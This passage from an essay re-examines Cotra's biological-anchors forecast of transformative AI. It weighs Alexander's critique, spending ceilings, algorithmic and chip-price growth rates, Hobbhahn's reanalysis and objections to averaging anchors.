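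Growth in training costs may soon slow toward her rate for a reason she didn't consider. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. On the current trend, runs reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, labs would need to add chips faster to keep costs growing at the same pace. If they didn't, and growth fell from 2.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year in 2027, spending starting from Grok 4's $0.5 billion would reach the ceiling in about 2036 instead of 2032.

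Another of Alexander's numbers makes Cotra's forecast look more accurate than it was. He writes that she and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year, compared with an actual 10.7-fold. But her factors multiply to only about 2.5, and 3.6 is the measured growth of computation, not counting algorithmic progress.

### Why algorithms matter more than spending

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months.

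She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test like image recognition but not for a model that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such a model might require progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

That adjustment delayed the arrival date considerably. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, as in the image study, the 2 × 10^35 FLOP run becomes affordable in 2043. If efficiency triples every year and Cotra's spending schedule is unchanged, the run becomes affordable in 2037. The whole 13-year improvement happens before spending reaches the ceiling, so at that rate the ceiling does not affect the date.

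Alexander argues that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The spreadsheet also limits algorithmic gains, which complicates that claim. The table shows when each anchor becomes affordable if efficiency triples every year, with and without those limits.

| Anchor | Original | Tripling, with Cotra's limits | Tripling, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
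| Short horizon | 2039 | 2038 | 2032 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2038 | 2034 |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2044 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2057 | 2055 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2045 |

With the limits in place, much faster algorithmic progress brings the anchors forward by less than four years, because algorithms reach their limit sooner and then stop improving. Correcting the forecast therefore means changing the assumptions about both how fast algorithms improve and how far they can improve. The limits look too low. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, it rose by 2.4 orders of magnitude, more than Cotra allowed the short-horizon anchor for the rest of the century.

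Researchers still disagree about the true rate. Alexander explains the fast progress by arguing that algorithms improve faster at the frontier of AI than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the gains. One reader replied that progress at the frontier should also slow once researchers use up the easy gains there. Alexander called this a good question and wasn't sure of the answer.

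*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that many individual improvements to language models had small effects. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, gave perhaps a threefold gain. Five other well-known changes add up to less than 1.5-fold, and tricks that earlier research left out are allotted another twofold. Together these come to at most ninefold, or two years of progress at a rate of threefold per year. The post counts other improvements separately, including those that let models handle longer texts, so ninefold isn't its estimate of total progress.

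Updating the model's assumption about chip prices, which nobody in this debate treats as a major error, also moves the median more than removing the ceiling would. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with 32% in Cotra's model. Using the faster rate alone moves the median from 2050 to 2046.

### All the measured rates together

If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year. This matches Alexander's total, although he splits the growth differently.

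If these rates continue from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, with no limits on chips or algorithms, spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2032, and the 2 × 10^35 FLOP run becomes affordable in late 2033. Without the ceiling, that would happen about five months earlier. If the calculation also counts algorithmic progress of threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the run becomes affordable in 2031, before spending reaches the ceiling.

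At these rates, if the cost of the largest run grew only with GDP from 2026 on, the same run would become affordable in 2037, less than four years later than with continued growth. On Cotra's original assumptions, freezing spending as a share of GDP delayed the run by nine years.

### Fixed rates and uncertain anchors

A single date from a calculation like this doesn't show how uncertain the growth rates are. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it uses single values for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms. He would have preferred a range of values for each, changing over time.

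A single estimate of algorithmic progress can hide a wide range of arrival dates. If a forecaster thinks algorithmic efficiency is equally likely to double every 2.5 years or triple every year, the 2 × 10^35 FLOP run is equally likely to become affordable in 2050 or 2037. Averaging the two growth rates first, in orders of magnitude, gives only a single date of 2040. Alexander thinks a formal analysis with ranges might have identified algorithmic progress as the critical input. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date Alexander considers the current median.

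Hobbhahn also reran the model with his own assumptions. His best guess had these changes:

- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years.
- A transformative model needs about 30 times less computation relative to the brain than Cotra assumed.
- The evolution and genome anchors get 4% of the weight together, instead of 20%.
- Chip prices halve every 2.8 years, slightly more slowly than in her model.

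Hobbhahn's median was 2036, compared with about 2052 for Cotra's model. He didn't list spending among his main changes. In the simplified calculation used here, his figures for algorithms, chips and the compute requirement move the date from 2050 to about 2040, and the new weights plausibly account for most of the remaining difference. These are dates when a training run becomes affordable, and Hobbhahn thought building and deploying the model could take up to four more years. He later decided he had been wrong to expect slower progress in chips, and by December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier.

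A critical reply to Alexander's post questions whether anyone should have averaged the anchors. It agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that guesses about a process nobody understands may have no connection to the true answer. The reply accepts that rough estimates often work. If you multiply five inputs that are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But that doesn't help if one input is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems may be irrelevant to how hard it is to train an AI.

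Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the result. The medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2047, which supports his claim, but the objection remains because that anchor could also be wrong. Switching from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one moves the date by 18 years, several times the effect of a tenfold change in the ceiling.

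The reply also argues that AI has sped up partly because models now do more computation while answering a question. Alexander thinks this change was too small to matter in a forecasting model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the reply agreed, arguing that long computation on a question soon costs more than hiring people to answer it. If the reply is right, however, a ceiling on training spending limits only part of what makes an AI system capable.
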